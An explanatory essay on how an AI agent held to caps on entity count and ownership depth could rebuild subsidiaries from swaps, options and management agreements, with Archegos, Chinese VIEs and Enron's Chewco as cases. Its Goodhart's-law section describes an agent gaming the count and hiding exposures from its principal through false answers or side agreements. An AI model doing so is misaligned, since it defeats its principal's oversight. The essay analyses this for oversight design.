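# Shifting complexity from entities into contracts to satisfy limits on entity count and nesting depth

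## What do limits on entity count and nesting depth ask of an agent?

Structural limits restrict the form of a set of business holdings, such as how many companies it may contain or how many layers of ownership may separate the top company from the lowest. A principal (the person or body an agent acts for) might set such limits for an AI agent that builds up and runs assets, hoping to keep the holdings simple enough to understand. But an agent that has used all the companies it is allowed can build with contracts instead.

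### Companies, contracts and accounts

An entity is a legal person, such as a company or a partnership, that can own assets and owe debts in its own name. If a company borrows to buy a warehouse and cannot repay, the lender can ordinarily pursue the company and its warehouse but not the shareholders' other property. That separation is much of the reason people form companies. One company can own another, which can own a third, and a diagram of who owns whom is an ownership tree, with the top company at the root. Nesting depth is the number of ownership layers between the top entity and the lowest. *Measures of Global Bank Complexity* (Cetorelli and Goldberg, 2014) numbers the layers the same way, with the ultimate parent directly owning its level 1 affiliates, which own the level 2 affiliates, and so on down to level 10 in the paper's bank data.

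A contract is a promise, or an exchange of promises, that a court will enforce, and a counterparty is the other party to it. Most contracts cover ordinary things like leases, loans and wages. A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on the value of something else or on an outside event. For example, a bakery might pay a fee today for a contract that pays out if the price of wheat passes a set level by December. Neither the bakery nor its counterparty needs to own any wheat. If the price passes that level in time, the counterparty owes the bakery money, but the contract is worth only as much as the counterparty can pay.

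A balance sheet lists what an entity owns and owes on a given date. For a group of companies, separate balance sheets can mislead, because a loan from one sister company to another appears as an asset on one and a debt on the other. Consolidation corrects this by adding together the balance sheets of the parent and the companies it controls and cancelling whatever they owe one another, as if the group were a single firm. The result depends heavily on how control is defined. Carmassi and Herring (2016), in *The Corporate Complexity of Global Systemically Important Banks*, note that banks often sponsored securitisation vehicles, which are entities that buy loans with money from investors, and kept their voting rights in them below the threshold for consolidation. The paper's count of subsidiaries probably missed many of those vehicles too.

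### Why a principal would count companies

The case for a cap starts with how complex corporate groups can become without one. The 29 banking groups that Carmassi and Herring studied had an average of about 500 majority-owned subsidiaries in 2002 and about 1,000 in 2013. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, its legal structure had little to do with how managers ran the business. Officials had to coordinate scores of proceedings in different countries, and information about the group fragmented as the group broke up.

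AI agents could increase the number of entities. In an abstract reproduced in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create if the law recognised them. Their owners could then split one activity among many entities with little capital in each, and a capital requirement that applies to each entity separately would become ineffective. A cap on the number of entities is an obvious response.

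It is also convenient, because a company comes into existence through a filing with a public registrar. A principal can compare the agent's list with the register and refuse to authorise a fifth company when the cap is four. Ownership layers are nearly as easy to check, at least where the register or the company's own books name the owners. Most private contracts, however, have no public register, so two parties can sign one without anyone else knowing.

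Counting companies is not straightforward, however. Carmassi and Herring found no definitive official source that reported subsidiaries consistently for all the banks they studied, so they relied on a commercial database. They also had to decide which companies to count, and included only those in which the bank held at least 50.01 percent at every link of the ownership chain. A raw count also gives a large company the same weight as an empty shell. Citigroup had 1,945 majority-owned subsidiaries in June 2014. Usable asset figures were available for 165 of them, and 31 of those had assets above $10 billion.

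Cetorelli and Goldberg studied 170 global banking organisations and found that larger banks had more affiliates, but the other measures of complexity they used, such as the spread of affiliates across countries and the variety of business lines, were not closely related to size. They point out that there is no single accepted measure of complexity. A principal who caps entities and layers is therefore limiting the parts of complexity that are easiest to see, which may well be sensible but leaves other parts unrestricted.

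### Thirteen companies, and a cap of four

Suppose a top company owns three companies, one for property, one for transport and one for lending. Each of these owns three operating companies. The property company, for example, has one for each of three buildings. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 entities and a nesting depth of 2. The principal finds this hard to follow and caps the structure at four entities and a depth of 1. The only four-entity tree within the depth limit is the top company with three subsidiaries directly beneath it.

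Any two companies in a group can lend to each other or guarantee each other's debts. On paper, reducing a group from 13 entities to four therefore cuts the number of pairs to ask about from 78 (13 × 12 ÷ 2) to six.

The agent has to eliminate nine companies, but the principal presumably still wants the rent from the three buildings. The agent could sell some of the buildings. It could instead move all three into the property company and dissolve the subsidiaries that held them, which is probably what the principal has in mind. This is simpler, but someone with a claim arising from one building, such as an injured tenant, could then seek payment from the value of the other two as well. Or the agent could sign contracts that do what the eliminated companies did, which neither cap restricts.

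### Three ways to respond

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to indicate once people or systems are rewarded for meeting it. Here the measure is the number of entities and layers. It is meant to indicate legibility, which is how quickly and accurately the principal can answer questions about what is owned, owed, controlled and at risk.

Agents with quite different motives can produce the outcome the law describes. Suppose an agent has no intention of manipulating the entity count and is simply instructed to earn a return and obey the caps. Before the caps, a new subsidiary was the cheapest way to keep the risks of one building away from the others. Now a subsidiary uses up one of four places, so the agent uses a contract instead, which is innocent substitution. Carmassi and Herring observe that legal entities have no intrinsic value apart from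 the activities they facilitate. Demand for companies therefore derives from demand for those activities, which remains when companies are capped. A steep rise in the registration fee would also push an agent towards contracts.

An agent can shift complexity from entities into contracts without being disloyal to its principal. The agent may file every contract where the principal can find it and answer every question truthfully. A conscientious human manager with a competent lawyer would probably do much the same, and might never notice that the holdings had become harder to understand.

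An agent optimises against the count when it chooses a structure for its effect on the count itself. If the principal rewards the agent for a low number of entities, or trains an AI system on that number, the agent may close a useful subsidiary that was within the cap and replace it with a costlier contract, because only the subsidiary adds to the count. A principal might spot this from arrangements that make little commercial sense except as a way to lower the count. The agent need not have hidden these arrangements.

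Concealment is deliberate only when the agent prefers a contract because the principal will fail to find or understand it, and acts to prevent the principal from doing so. The agent might give a false answer or use a side agreement, a separate and often undisclosed promise that changes the effect of a main contract.

A principal who finds a guarantee in the files cannot tell from its wording whether the agent signed it to save money, to improve a score or to hide a debt. The motive matters because the remedies differ. Better honesty training, or a monitor that looks for deceptive intent, would help against concealment but would not stop an agent from replacing entities with contracts innocently, so an agent could pass every test of loyalty and still leave its principal with holdings that no human can follow.

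### What AI agents can own and sign in late 2026

AI agents already run small businesses in practice. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. In the United States, however, an AI agent is not a legal person, and what it buys belongs to the person or entity behind it.

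Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill on the subject by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A more detailed Ohio bill, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning property and from holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

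Signing contracts is much easier for an agent than ownership. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", a term broad enough to include modern AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). Under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Every state except New York has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on the same subject, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts rule, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms, so a principal can owe duties under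 a contract that no person has read.

The principal generally owes those duties, never the software, but how far this responsibility extends is unsettled. Under the usual agency-law tests, as Baker McKenzie describes them, a principal is responsible for acts that it authorised, expressly or by implication (actual authority), and for acts that its own words or conduct led an outsider reasonably to think it had authorised (apparent authority). Applying these tests to an AI agent means looking at the permissions, credentials and system access that the company gave it. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* identifies the open question as when an earlier delegation, together with the agent's later actions, amounts to the principal's assent. In California, at least, a defendant that developed or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though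 other defences remain available.

Forming a company seems to involve more human steps than signing a contract. Government Technology reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, said agentic AI probably could not start a limited liability company because of the "human touches" involved. If that is right, an AI agent has some reason to favour contracts even when no principal has limited entity count or nesting depth.

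Delaware may change this. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent would manage day to day. Within a supervised trial programme, the AIC could hold property, take on obligations and go to court in its own name. They argue that legal form makes an autonomous system "legible to law", by which they largely mean that an injured party has someone to sue. This is narrower than a principal being able to understand what the company holds. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that both have a stake in the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme and John Nay founded the firm that is building it. As of 19 November 2026, the bill was a draft that no legislator had introduced.

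The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) allows each AIC only one member, meaning its owner, and bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC. It does not clearly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary Delaware company that owns a second AIC, since ordinary Delaware companies are eligible members, but a state committee would have to approve the second AIC as well.

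The draft bill sets no comparable cap on contracts. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, its principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do, and the draft excludes only banking by name. The AIC would be liable for its own debts. Its owner generally would not be, as long as the AIC had adequate capital and the owner had not used it for fraud or let it act outside its stated purpose.

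The draft does affect contracts in other ways. An AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones that fall due only if some event occurs, by a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. The AI manager must document every action in a signed record, and the owner may inspect any record the AIC keeps. These rules help an owner facing several thousand pages of derivatives only if someone can value the contracts and work out their combined effect.

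## How can a contract do the work of a subsidiary?

A company that owns all the shares in a subsidiary receives the subsidiary's profits and bears its losses, up to the value of the shares. It controls what the subsidiary does, usually by choosing the directors, and it can sell the subsidiary. The subsidiary's assets also stay separate, so the subsidiary's lenders have a claim on them ahead of the parent's creditors. These benefits normally come together with the shares, but lawyers can write a contract for each of them.

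A total return swap is a contract that gives one side the profits and losses on an asset it does not own, in exchange for a financing fee. For example, if a bank holds the shares of a company that owns a building, it can use a swap to pass on every dividend and any rise in the shares' value. The other side pays the bank a fee much like interest and compensates it for any fall. The bank still owns the shares but bears almost none of their risk, unless the other side cannot pay.

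Control can come from a management agreement, which appoints an outsider to run the business, or from a voting agreement, in which a shareholder promises to vote as someone else directs. *Control Capture and Competition* (2026), an essay on antitrust law, argues that a contract can give one firm control of another without meeting the legal definition of a merger, and that such contracts should need the same government review as mergers.

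A call option can replace the right to sell, though slightly less directly. It gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something at an agreed price. A company that has sold its subsidiary but kept a call option can buy the subsidiary back and sell it to someone else. Meanwhile, the new owner cannot safely sell the subsidiary, because the company may exercise the option.

The nearest contractual substitute for a subsidiary's separation of assets is a security interest, such as a mortgage, which gives a creditor a claim on particular property ahead of other creditors if the debtor fails to pay. This substitute is less complete than those for a subsidiary's other functions.

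### Rebuilding a share from options and cash

Under certain assumptions, contracts can reproduce the cash flows of a share exactly. The standard statement of this is put-call parity. A put option is the reverse of a call: it gives its holder the right to sell at an agreed price. Take a call and a put on the same share, with the same exercise price K, which their holders can use only on one date, T years from now. If C and P are the prices of the call and the put today, S is the price of the share today and r is the interest rate, compounded continuously, then

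C − P = S − K·exp(−rT)

The last term is the amount that someone would have to deposit today to have K on the exercise date.

To see why the formula holds, suppose an investor buys the call and sells the put. If the share ends above K, the investor exercises the call and buys the share for K. If it ends below K, the put's holder sells the share to the investor for K. Either way, the investor pays K for the share, using the money from a deposit of K·exp(−rT). The options and the deposit together therefore deliver one share on the exercise date, just as buying the share today would. If the two routes cost different amounts, a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference without risk.

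Let S and K both be 100, with an interest rate of 5% and one year to run. The deposit is 100 × exp(−0.05), or about 95.12, so C − P is about 4.88. The investor spends 4.88 on the options and 95.12 on the deposit, for a total of 100, the price of the share. If the share ends the year at 130, the call is worth 30 and the deposit has grown to 100, so the investor has 130, as a shareholder would. If the share ends at 70, the put costs the investor 30 of the 100 on deposit, leaving 70, which is again what a shareholder would have.

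The formula assumes that the share pays no dividend during the year, that everyone can borrow and lend at the same rate, that nobody defaults, and that traders can buy and sell the share freely. But shares in a company that owns one building rarely trade, so the two sides have to negotiate the price of such options. The payoffs still match if both sides agree on what the company is worth at the end of the year. The options carry no votes, so an agent that wants control has to get it from another contract.

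An agent can get the same exposure from a single swap as from two options and a deposit, so the number of contracts is a poor measure of how much is at stake.

### Converting the thirteen companies

Suppose the principal caps the 13-company group at four entities and a depth of 1. To comply, the agent has the property, transport and lending companies sell their nine operating companies to outside holders, such as banks or investment funds. For each company sold, the seller signs a total return swap, a call option and a management agreement with the buyer. The group now meets both caps but has 27 new contracts (9 × 3).

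All nine companies still exist, own the buildings and run the other businesses, but they are now in other people's ownership trees. If each has a different holder, a principal who wants to know who could owe money to whom must consider 22 legal persons (4 + 9 + 9), up from 13, and 231 pairs, up from 78.

Suppose one building company is worth $1 million at the start of the year. In the original structure, it makes a profit of $80,000, pays that to the property company as a dividend, and rises in value by $30,000. The property company is therefore $110,000 better off.

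In the converted structure, the property company has sold the building company for $1 million and deposited the money at 5%. The outside holder receives the $80,000 dividend and owns shares that have risen by $30,000, so it owes the property company $110,000 under the swap. The property company owes the holder a 5% financing fee of $50,000, which the interest on its deposit covers, so its gain is again $110,000. The holder has earned $50,000 on $1 million, as a lender would have, and in economic terms it is one.

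The agent should set the option's price so that the property company can buy the building company back at its current value, now $1,030,000. If the option fixed the price at $1 million, the property company would collect the rise in value twice, once under the swap and again under the option.

Suppose instead that a tenant is badly injured, and a court orders the building company to pay $1.5 million. The company has no insurance and owns only the building. In the original structure, the company fails, the tenant recovers about $1 million from the building, and the property company loses its investment but does not owe the missing $500,000. In the converted structure, the holder's shares become worthless, and the swap obliges the property company to cover the holder's $1 million loss, which it can pay from its deposit. The tenant is still $500,000 short. Limited liability survives the conversion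 because the building company is still a separate company, whoever owns it. However, the management agreement may give the tenant a reason to sue the property company as well, for running the building badly.

The two versions have different results if the property company has spent the deposit. A parent whose subsidiary fails writes off its investment and may lose nothing more. A company with a swap owes $1 million in cash, and if it can't pay, it may fail too and default on its other contracts. The caps don't stop an agent from spending the proceeds of all nine sales on further exposure, as the investment firm Archegos did on a much larger scale with borrowed money and swaps before it collapsed in 2021.

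The conversion also has costs, including legal fees, tax and whatever margin the holders charge, so a cautious agent would convert only as many companies as the caps required.

### Control without shares in China

An outside holder who owns the company outright could stop cooperating with the management agreement, but Chinese technology companies have depended on a similar arrangement for more than 25 years. Chinese law restricts foreigners from owning shares in companies in certain industries, including much of the internet sector. The web portal Sina pioneered the arrangement as a way around this restriction for its American listing in 2000, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026), and Alibaba and Tencent later used it too.

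The arrangement is a variable interest entity, or VIE. *China in Tax Havens* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The founders set up a shell company in the Cayman Islands and list it on an exchange such as New York's. The shell signs a series of contracts with the Chinese operating company and its Chinese owners. Together, these contracts are meant to give the shell control of the operating company and a claim on whatever income is left after its costs, although none of them is formally a share.

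The shell can then include the operating company in its consolidated accounts, while the operating company tells Chinese regulators that Chinese residents own all of it. Both statements can be correct because accountants look at control and the regulators look at shares. The term "variable interest entity" comes from accounting. American standard-setters introduced the concept after Enron, an energy company, had used special entities to conceal losses, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's regulations on variable interest entity structure and recent developments*. They wanted companies to consolidate the entities they controlled through contracts. A principal who also counted companies by control might still find 13 in the converted example.

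Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, shows how much a company's ownership can differ from who funds it. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, owns about 79% of the company inside China, while investors including Alibaba and Tencent have invested more than $2.2 billion in the structure offshore, according to Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026).

About two-thirds of Chinese companies listed in the United States use a VIE, according to a Congressional Research Service review cited in the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to SEC on VIE Structures and PRC-linked Broker Dealers* (2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2025) counted 286 such listed companies in March 2025, worth $1.1 trillion, which would imply that roughly 190 of them use VIEs. Their share of the $1.1 trillion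 is harder to estimate. According to Clayton and colleagues, about 70% of foreign funds' investment in Chinese shares went through tax havens at the end of 2020, but not all of it went into VIEs.

Investors in a VIE still have weaker rights than they would as shareholders in the operating company. The senators' letter warns that they cannot vote as shareholders in the operating company and have little or no protection if it goes bankrupt. The Chinese government could also decide at any time that the contracts break Chinese law, and impose penalties or revoke the company's licences.

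The people who legally own the operating company may also gain dangerous leverage over the group. Fried and Kamar (2021) argue in *Alibaba* that Jack Ma could effectively control Alibaba with only about 5% of its shares because he controlled a different firm, Ant Group. Controlling Ant let him dominate Alibaba's board and gave him an indirect ability to disable, and perhaps seize, licences that Alibaba needed and its VIEs held. An agent that places nine companies with outside holders gives each holder some leverage of this kind, especially if the group cannot easily do without that holder's company.

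China tolerated VIEs for two decades without clearly approving them. Shanghai's STAR market accepted its first VIE listing in October 2020, but a 2022 analysis on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs concluded that this did not endorse the structure in general. The government's 2021 list of restricted industries then barred foreign investors from taking part in management, which limits their use of control contracts, according to Winston & Strawn's *China's 2021 Negative List Increases Risks of VIE Investment*.

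Since 2023, companies that want to list abroad through an offshore holding structure have had to file with China's securities regulator. Caixin counted 28 VIEs among the 470 filings by April 2026. That number may be slightly low, because Chambers' *Private Equity 2025* (2025) counted 28 approvals by the middle of 2025 and the regulator has cleared at least one more since. VIEs are a small minority of recent listings, but the regulator denied in March 2026 that it had banned them outright.

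In November 2026 Beijing went further, telling law firms that "red-chip" companies set up after the 2023 rules must move their legal home to China before they can list abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Red-chip companies are registered abroad but control businesses in China through shares or contracts. The reported guidance applies to new listings by young firms, so it does not by itself undo the VIEs already trading in New York and Hong Kong.

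The record suggests that control by contract can work for a long time and at great scale, but it depends on the goodwill of whoever can enforce or cancel the contracts. An agent's contracts would probably be safer than a VIE's. A VIE is vulnerable largely because it exists to get around a legal restriction. A principal's cap on entities is a private instruction, and a court would not usually refuse to enforce an ordinary management agreement just because one side signed it to stay within such a cap.

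### What contracts struggle to copy

Economists often describe a firm as a nexus of contracts, the common party to separate agreements with its workers, suppliers, lenders and customers. *A Nexus of Contracts Theory of Legal Entities* (Ayotte and Hansmann, 2011) quotes a 1976 passage in which Jensen and Meckling described the firm as a "legal fiction" at the centre of these agreements. If a company were only that, contracts should be able to replace it completely.

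Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, accept that a firm is a nexus of contracts but argue that contracts alone cannot practicably keep the firm's pool of assets apart from its owners' other property. A firm needs that pool to back its promises, and managers who can commit it to agreements. Organisational law, their term for the law of companies, partnerships and similar bodies, provides the separation, which they call asset partitioning. One part, limited liability, protects the owners' property from the firm's creditors. The other part, which they consider much more important, gives the firm's creditors a claim on the firm's property ahead of the owners' creditors. In most companies it also stops an owner's creditors from forcing the firm to sell its assets to pay them.

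Suppose the agent dissolved the three building companies, moved the buildings into the property company and tried to recreate the separation by contract, promising the lender for one building first claim on that building. But the property company's existing creditors have a claim on everything it owns, and a deal with one lender cannot take that away. Without a security interest, the property company would need a waiver from every other creditor, including future ones.

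Hansmann and Kraakman give two reasons why this would fail. Drafting and negotiating the waivers would cost too much, particularly as the assets and creditors kept changing. The property company would also have an incentive to leave the waiver out of a new loan, especially when it was short of money and a lender would charge more for accepting a lower rank. The first lender could then sue only the property company, which might have nothing left, and not the new creditor, who had never agreed to the waiver. Organisational law avoids both problems by applying the same ranking to everyone, whether or not it is in their contracts.

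The cost argument has probably weakened since 2000, because an AI agent could draft and track thousands of waivers cheaply. It would still need each creditor's consent, and the temptation to omit a waiver would remain. Some creditors, such as the injured tenant, never sign a contract with the company about its debts. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) offers a different account of what organisational law is for, but it credits the theory with "unrivaled supremacy" among business law scholars.

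The converted structure does not really contradict Hansmann and Kraakman, because its separation comes from nine companies that still exist and that someone else now owns, not from contracts. Hansmann and Kraakman discuss a similar device, in which owners transfer their assets to a manager who promises to run them for the owners' benefit. This can protect the assets from the owners' creditors, but it exposes them to the manager's creditors, because the manager now holds title.

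The outside holders pose the same problem. If one of them goes bankrupt, its creditors can claim the shares in the building company. The property company still has the $1 million from the sale, but it may have to claim the $110,000 it has earned under the swap alongside other creditors. If they recover 40 cents on the dollar, it gets $44,000. It may also lose the management agreement and the chance to use its option, and therefore lose the building. The property company did not face this risk when it owned the shares itself. Hansmann and Kraakman observe that in countries without trust law, people who use such arrangements almost always choose a bank or another institution with enough safe assets that it is unlikely to fail, and a prudent agent would also choose such a holder.

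#### Secured lending

An agent could reduce the danger by having each holder pledge the building company's shares as security for what it owes. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that secured lending can replace organisational law in general. Under the American rules they describe, a debtor can pledge property it will acquire later, but each secured creditor must be named in a filing. A business that wanted to protect all its suppliers, workers and customers would have to file again almost every time it dealt with someone new.

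That objection is persuasive for a large retailer but much less so for the converted example, which has nine known holders and where the protection would take nine filings. Small businesses already borrow similarly, often from a single bank that takes security over nearly everything they own. Security interests therefore weaken Hansmann and Kraakman's claim considerably when the creditors are few and stable.

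Security interests do not prevent creditors from forcing a sale, and American bankruptcy courts sometimes give secured creditors less than their ranking promises. This is one reason companies often move assets into a special entity before borrowing against them, rather than pledging the assets directly. Hansmann and Kraakman consider that advantage of entities fairly modest.

Filing also puts the arrangement on a public record, where other creditors learn of it and a principal can search for it. The contract that best protects the agent is therefore also one of the easiest to find. An agent that wanted to hide the arrangement would have to accept more risk from the holder's bankruptcy.

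#### Trusts

A trust protects against the same danger more completely. A trustee holds legal title to property for someone else's benefit, and the trustee's personal creditors generally cannot reach that property. If each holder kept the building company's shares in trust for the property company, a holder's bankruptcy would do far less damage.

Hansmann and Kraakman classify the trust as a legal entity, so they do not see it as an exception to their theory. Their reason is that trust law separates the trustee's property into two pools, which private agreements could not do. But lawyers have often said that a trust has no legal personality, so a principal who caps the number of legal persons might not count trusts. Many trusts also appear on no public register. The agent would then have stayed within the cap even though, as the theory holds, it needed organisational law. Principals can close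 this gap by counting trusts as entities.

#### Moving a business in one piece

Ayotte and Hansmann point out that entities are also good at keeping a group of contracts together. A business often consists mostly of contracts, and each counterparty cares what happens to the other contracts. A landlord who rents a shop to a profitable chain does not want the lease transferred by itself to a weaker firm. The chain's owner wants to be able to sell the whole business without asking every supplier for permission.

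An entity can keep a group of contracts together while letting its owner sell them as a group. The entity signs all the contracts and promises not to transfer any of them separately, but its owner can sell the shares. American courts do not generally treat a sale of shares as a transfer of the company's contracts, even when the other party had refused to let the contract pass to that buyer. Without an entity, each contract would have to identify the others that must move with it. Boeing uses 700 suppliers for one aeroplane, so each of the 700 contracts would have to refer to the 699 others, and all of them would need updating whenever a supplier changed.

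Ayotte and Hansmann (2013), in *Legal Entities as Transferable Bundles of Contracts*, claim only that an entity is likely to be easier and more reliable than the alternatives, not that it is indispensable. They examined 287 supply contracts and leases and found that the parties regularly allowed transfer only as a bundle, most often using a legal entity to define it. They offer this as evidence that their theory captures what the parties want. However, those parties could form as many companies as they liked, so the sample does not show what they would have done if the number had been capped.

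The difficulty is moderate in the converted example, because each operating company comes with only three contracts, and they can easily be written to refer to one another. The property company could once have sold a building company by transferring its shares, but to pass on the same position now, it has to transfer a swap, an option and a management agreement. It will normally also need the holder's consent to be released from its obligations under them. A principal who wanted to close the position would face the same task, and would first have to work out which three of the 27 contracts belonged together.

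## How can a firm with few entities carry large exposures that outsiders cannot see?

A principal could find the converted group's 27 contracts in the group's own files, but lenders, trading partners and regulators usually have only public registers, published accounts and whatever the firm tells them. Firms have used derivatives, side agreements and guarantees to build up very large exposures that these outsiders could not see. Some of these firms were large. Citigroup, for example, had a great many subsidiaries, but an important part of its risk before 2008 was in vehicles not counted among them.

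### Derivatives: Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a firm that invests a single fortune, in this case Bill Hwang's. According to the SEC (2022), the American markets regulator, Archegos was worth about $1.5 billion in March 2020 and had $10 billion of exposure. At its peak a year later, it was worth more than $36 billion and had $160 billion of exposure.

Hwang built much of this exposure with total return swaps on the shares of a few companies. Archegos agreed a swap with a bank and handed over collateral worth a fraction of the shares' value. The bank typically bought the shares itself, so that its gains on them would cover what it owed Archegos. If the price rose, Archegos could use its profit as collateral for more swaps, and the banks would buy more shares, which tended to push the price up again. The SEC alleged that Hwang often entered into swaps for no economic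 purpose except to raise prices.

Investment managers with more than $100 million in American shares must report their holdings every quarter. Hwang never filed such a report, apparently because the swaps left the shares with the banks (Burton and Maloney, 2021, *Archegos founder was amassing enormous hidden fortune when his bets all unraveled*). Banks reported holding at least 68% of the shares of GSX Techedu, a Chinese tutoring company, and 29% of ViacomCBS, an American media company. Archegos had bet heavily on both. The filings listed the banks, which own shares for many reasons, but not the customer who stood to gain or lose.

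The banks knew that Archegos was their customer. But Archegos had at least ten counterparties, and each had little or no view of its swaps with the others, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*.

Archegos collapsed in March 2021, after ViacomCBS announced that it would sell new shares and its share price fell 9% the next day. By that Thursday, Archegos's portfolio had lost 27% of its value, Burton and Maloney report. A firm with $36 billion of its own money and $160 billion of exposure loses everything if its positions fall by 22.5% (36 ÷ 160). A fall of 27% would cost it about $43 billion, or $7 billion more than it had. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sources, but it shows why Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for more collateral. The banks lost more than $10 billion.

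#### What the swaps hid and what staff lied about

Archegos could keep much of its exposure secret without lying. It could keep its swaps out of public filings, and one bank would not ordinarily learn what Archegos had agreed with another. The banks knew they could not see the whole portfolio, so they asked about it. The SEC alleged that Archegos repeatedly and deliberately misled them about how large and concentrated its positions were and how quickly it could raise cash, in order to persuade them to let it trade more.

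If the staff had told the banks the truth, the banks could have refused further trades or demanded more collateral, but the public would still not have known about the positions. The swaps also made the lies hard to detect, because banks had no register where they could look up a customer's other positions.

In July 2024 a jury found Hwang guilty over a collapse that cost shareholders $100 billion, according to Fortune's *Billionaire hedge funder sipped a drink as he was found criminally responsible* (2024). It also convicted Patrick Halligan, Archegos's chief financial officer, of racketeering and of defrauding the banks. Edward Imperatore, a lawyer quoted by Morrison Foerster (2024), called the case "a murky area of the law" because the definition of market manipulation is debatable, but he doubted that an appeal would succeed. Hwang is serving 18 years in prison and asked a court in December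 2025 to cancel the order that he repay his victims, according to Law360's *USA v. HWANG*. The firm's former director of risk avoided prison because he had cooperated extensively.

A principal is better placed than any of these banks because it can demand every contract its agent has signed. If it relies on the agent's summary instead, it is in much the same position as the banks.

#### Hidden ownership

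The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black described the gap in the disclosure rules in *The New Vote Buying* in 2006. They used the term "hidden ownership" for an economic interest in a company's shares that goes undisclosed because the rules depend mainly on who can vote. They also called this ownership "morphable", because an investor who holds it through a swap with a bank can often end the swap, buy the shares the bank has been holding as a hedge, and so gain the votes within days. In one of their examples, the hedge fund firm Perry had swaps on Rubicon, a New Zealand company, and emerged as the holder of about 16% of Rubicon shortly before a shareholders' meeting in 2002.

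American rules have closed only part of this gap. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose the stake, but a swap that pays out only in cash does not normally count toward the 5%. It can count if it gives the investor influence over the votes, or if the investor uses it to evade the rule. After Archegos collapsed, the SEC proposed requiring anyone with a large enough position in swaps on shares or corporate debt to report it publicly, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

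Regulators can see more than they could when Archegos failed. Since November 2021, the parties to such swaps have had to report them to central databases, so an official could in principle add up one firm's positions across ten banks. The public data omit the parties' names, so a bank still cannot look up its customer's positions at other banks.

### Side agreements: Enron and Chewco

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, each put $250 million into a partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it, and JEDI's debts stayed off Enron's balance sheet. Four years later, Enron wanted to buy CalPERS out so that the fund would invest in a larger partnership. Unless another partner replaced CalPERS, Enron would have to consolidate JEDI.

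Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, describe what Enron did next. The three were Enron directors who investigated the company's partnerships for its board. They could not compel testimony, and several central figures refused to answer their questions.

Enron helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, form an entity called Chewco, which bought CalPERS's interest for $383 million. The accounting rules of the time let a company leave such an entity off its accounts if an independent owner controlled it and outsiders had a real investment at risk in it, equal to at least 3% of its capital, or about $11.5 million for Chewco.

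Most of the rest came from a $240 million Barclays Bank loan, which Enron guaranteed, and a $132 million advance from JEDI itself. Nobody could find an outside investor for the last $11.5 million. Kopper put in about $125,000, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through two shell companies called Big River and Little River. The documents for the Barclays funding looked like loan agreements but had titles such as "certificates" and required the shells to pay "yield" rather than interest. Barclays could therefore treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an owner's investment. Powers and colleagues note that such arrangements were not unusual at the time.

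Barclays wanted protection for its $11.4 million. On 30 December 1997, Enron and Chewco signed a letter agreement that let Chewco use part of a payment from JEDI to put $6.6 million in cash into reserve accounts, which Chewco's shells pledged to Barclays. JEDI, the partnership that Enron wanted to keep off its books, thus supplied the cash that protected the supposed outside investor. That left at most $4.9 million of the $11.5 million at risk, about 1.3% of Chewco's capital, so Chewco failed the 3% test.

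The evidence conflicts on how secret the letter was. Many who worked on the deal, including the Enron officer who signed the letter, told the investigators they did not remember the reserve accounts. Others said people had discussed the accounts openly, and documents from the time support this. The chief executive of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, testified that the firm knew about the $11.4 million but not about the cash that secured it. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether carelessness or self-interest explained the failure. They point out that Enron had every reason to make sure Chewco passed.

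In October 2001, after press reports about Chewco, Enron's board asked for a briefing, and staff who reviewed the files found the documents on the reserve accounts. Enron then had to add Chewco and JEDI to its accounts from 1997 onwards, with these effects:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
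| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million | $628 million |

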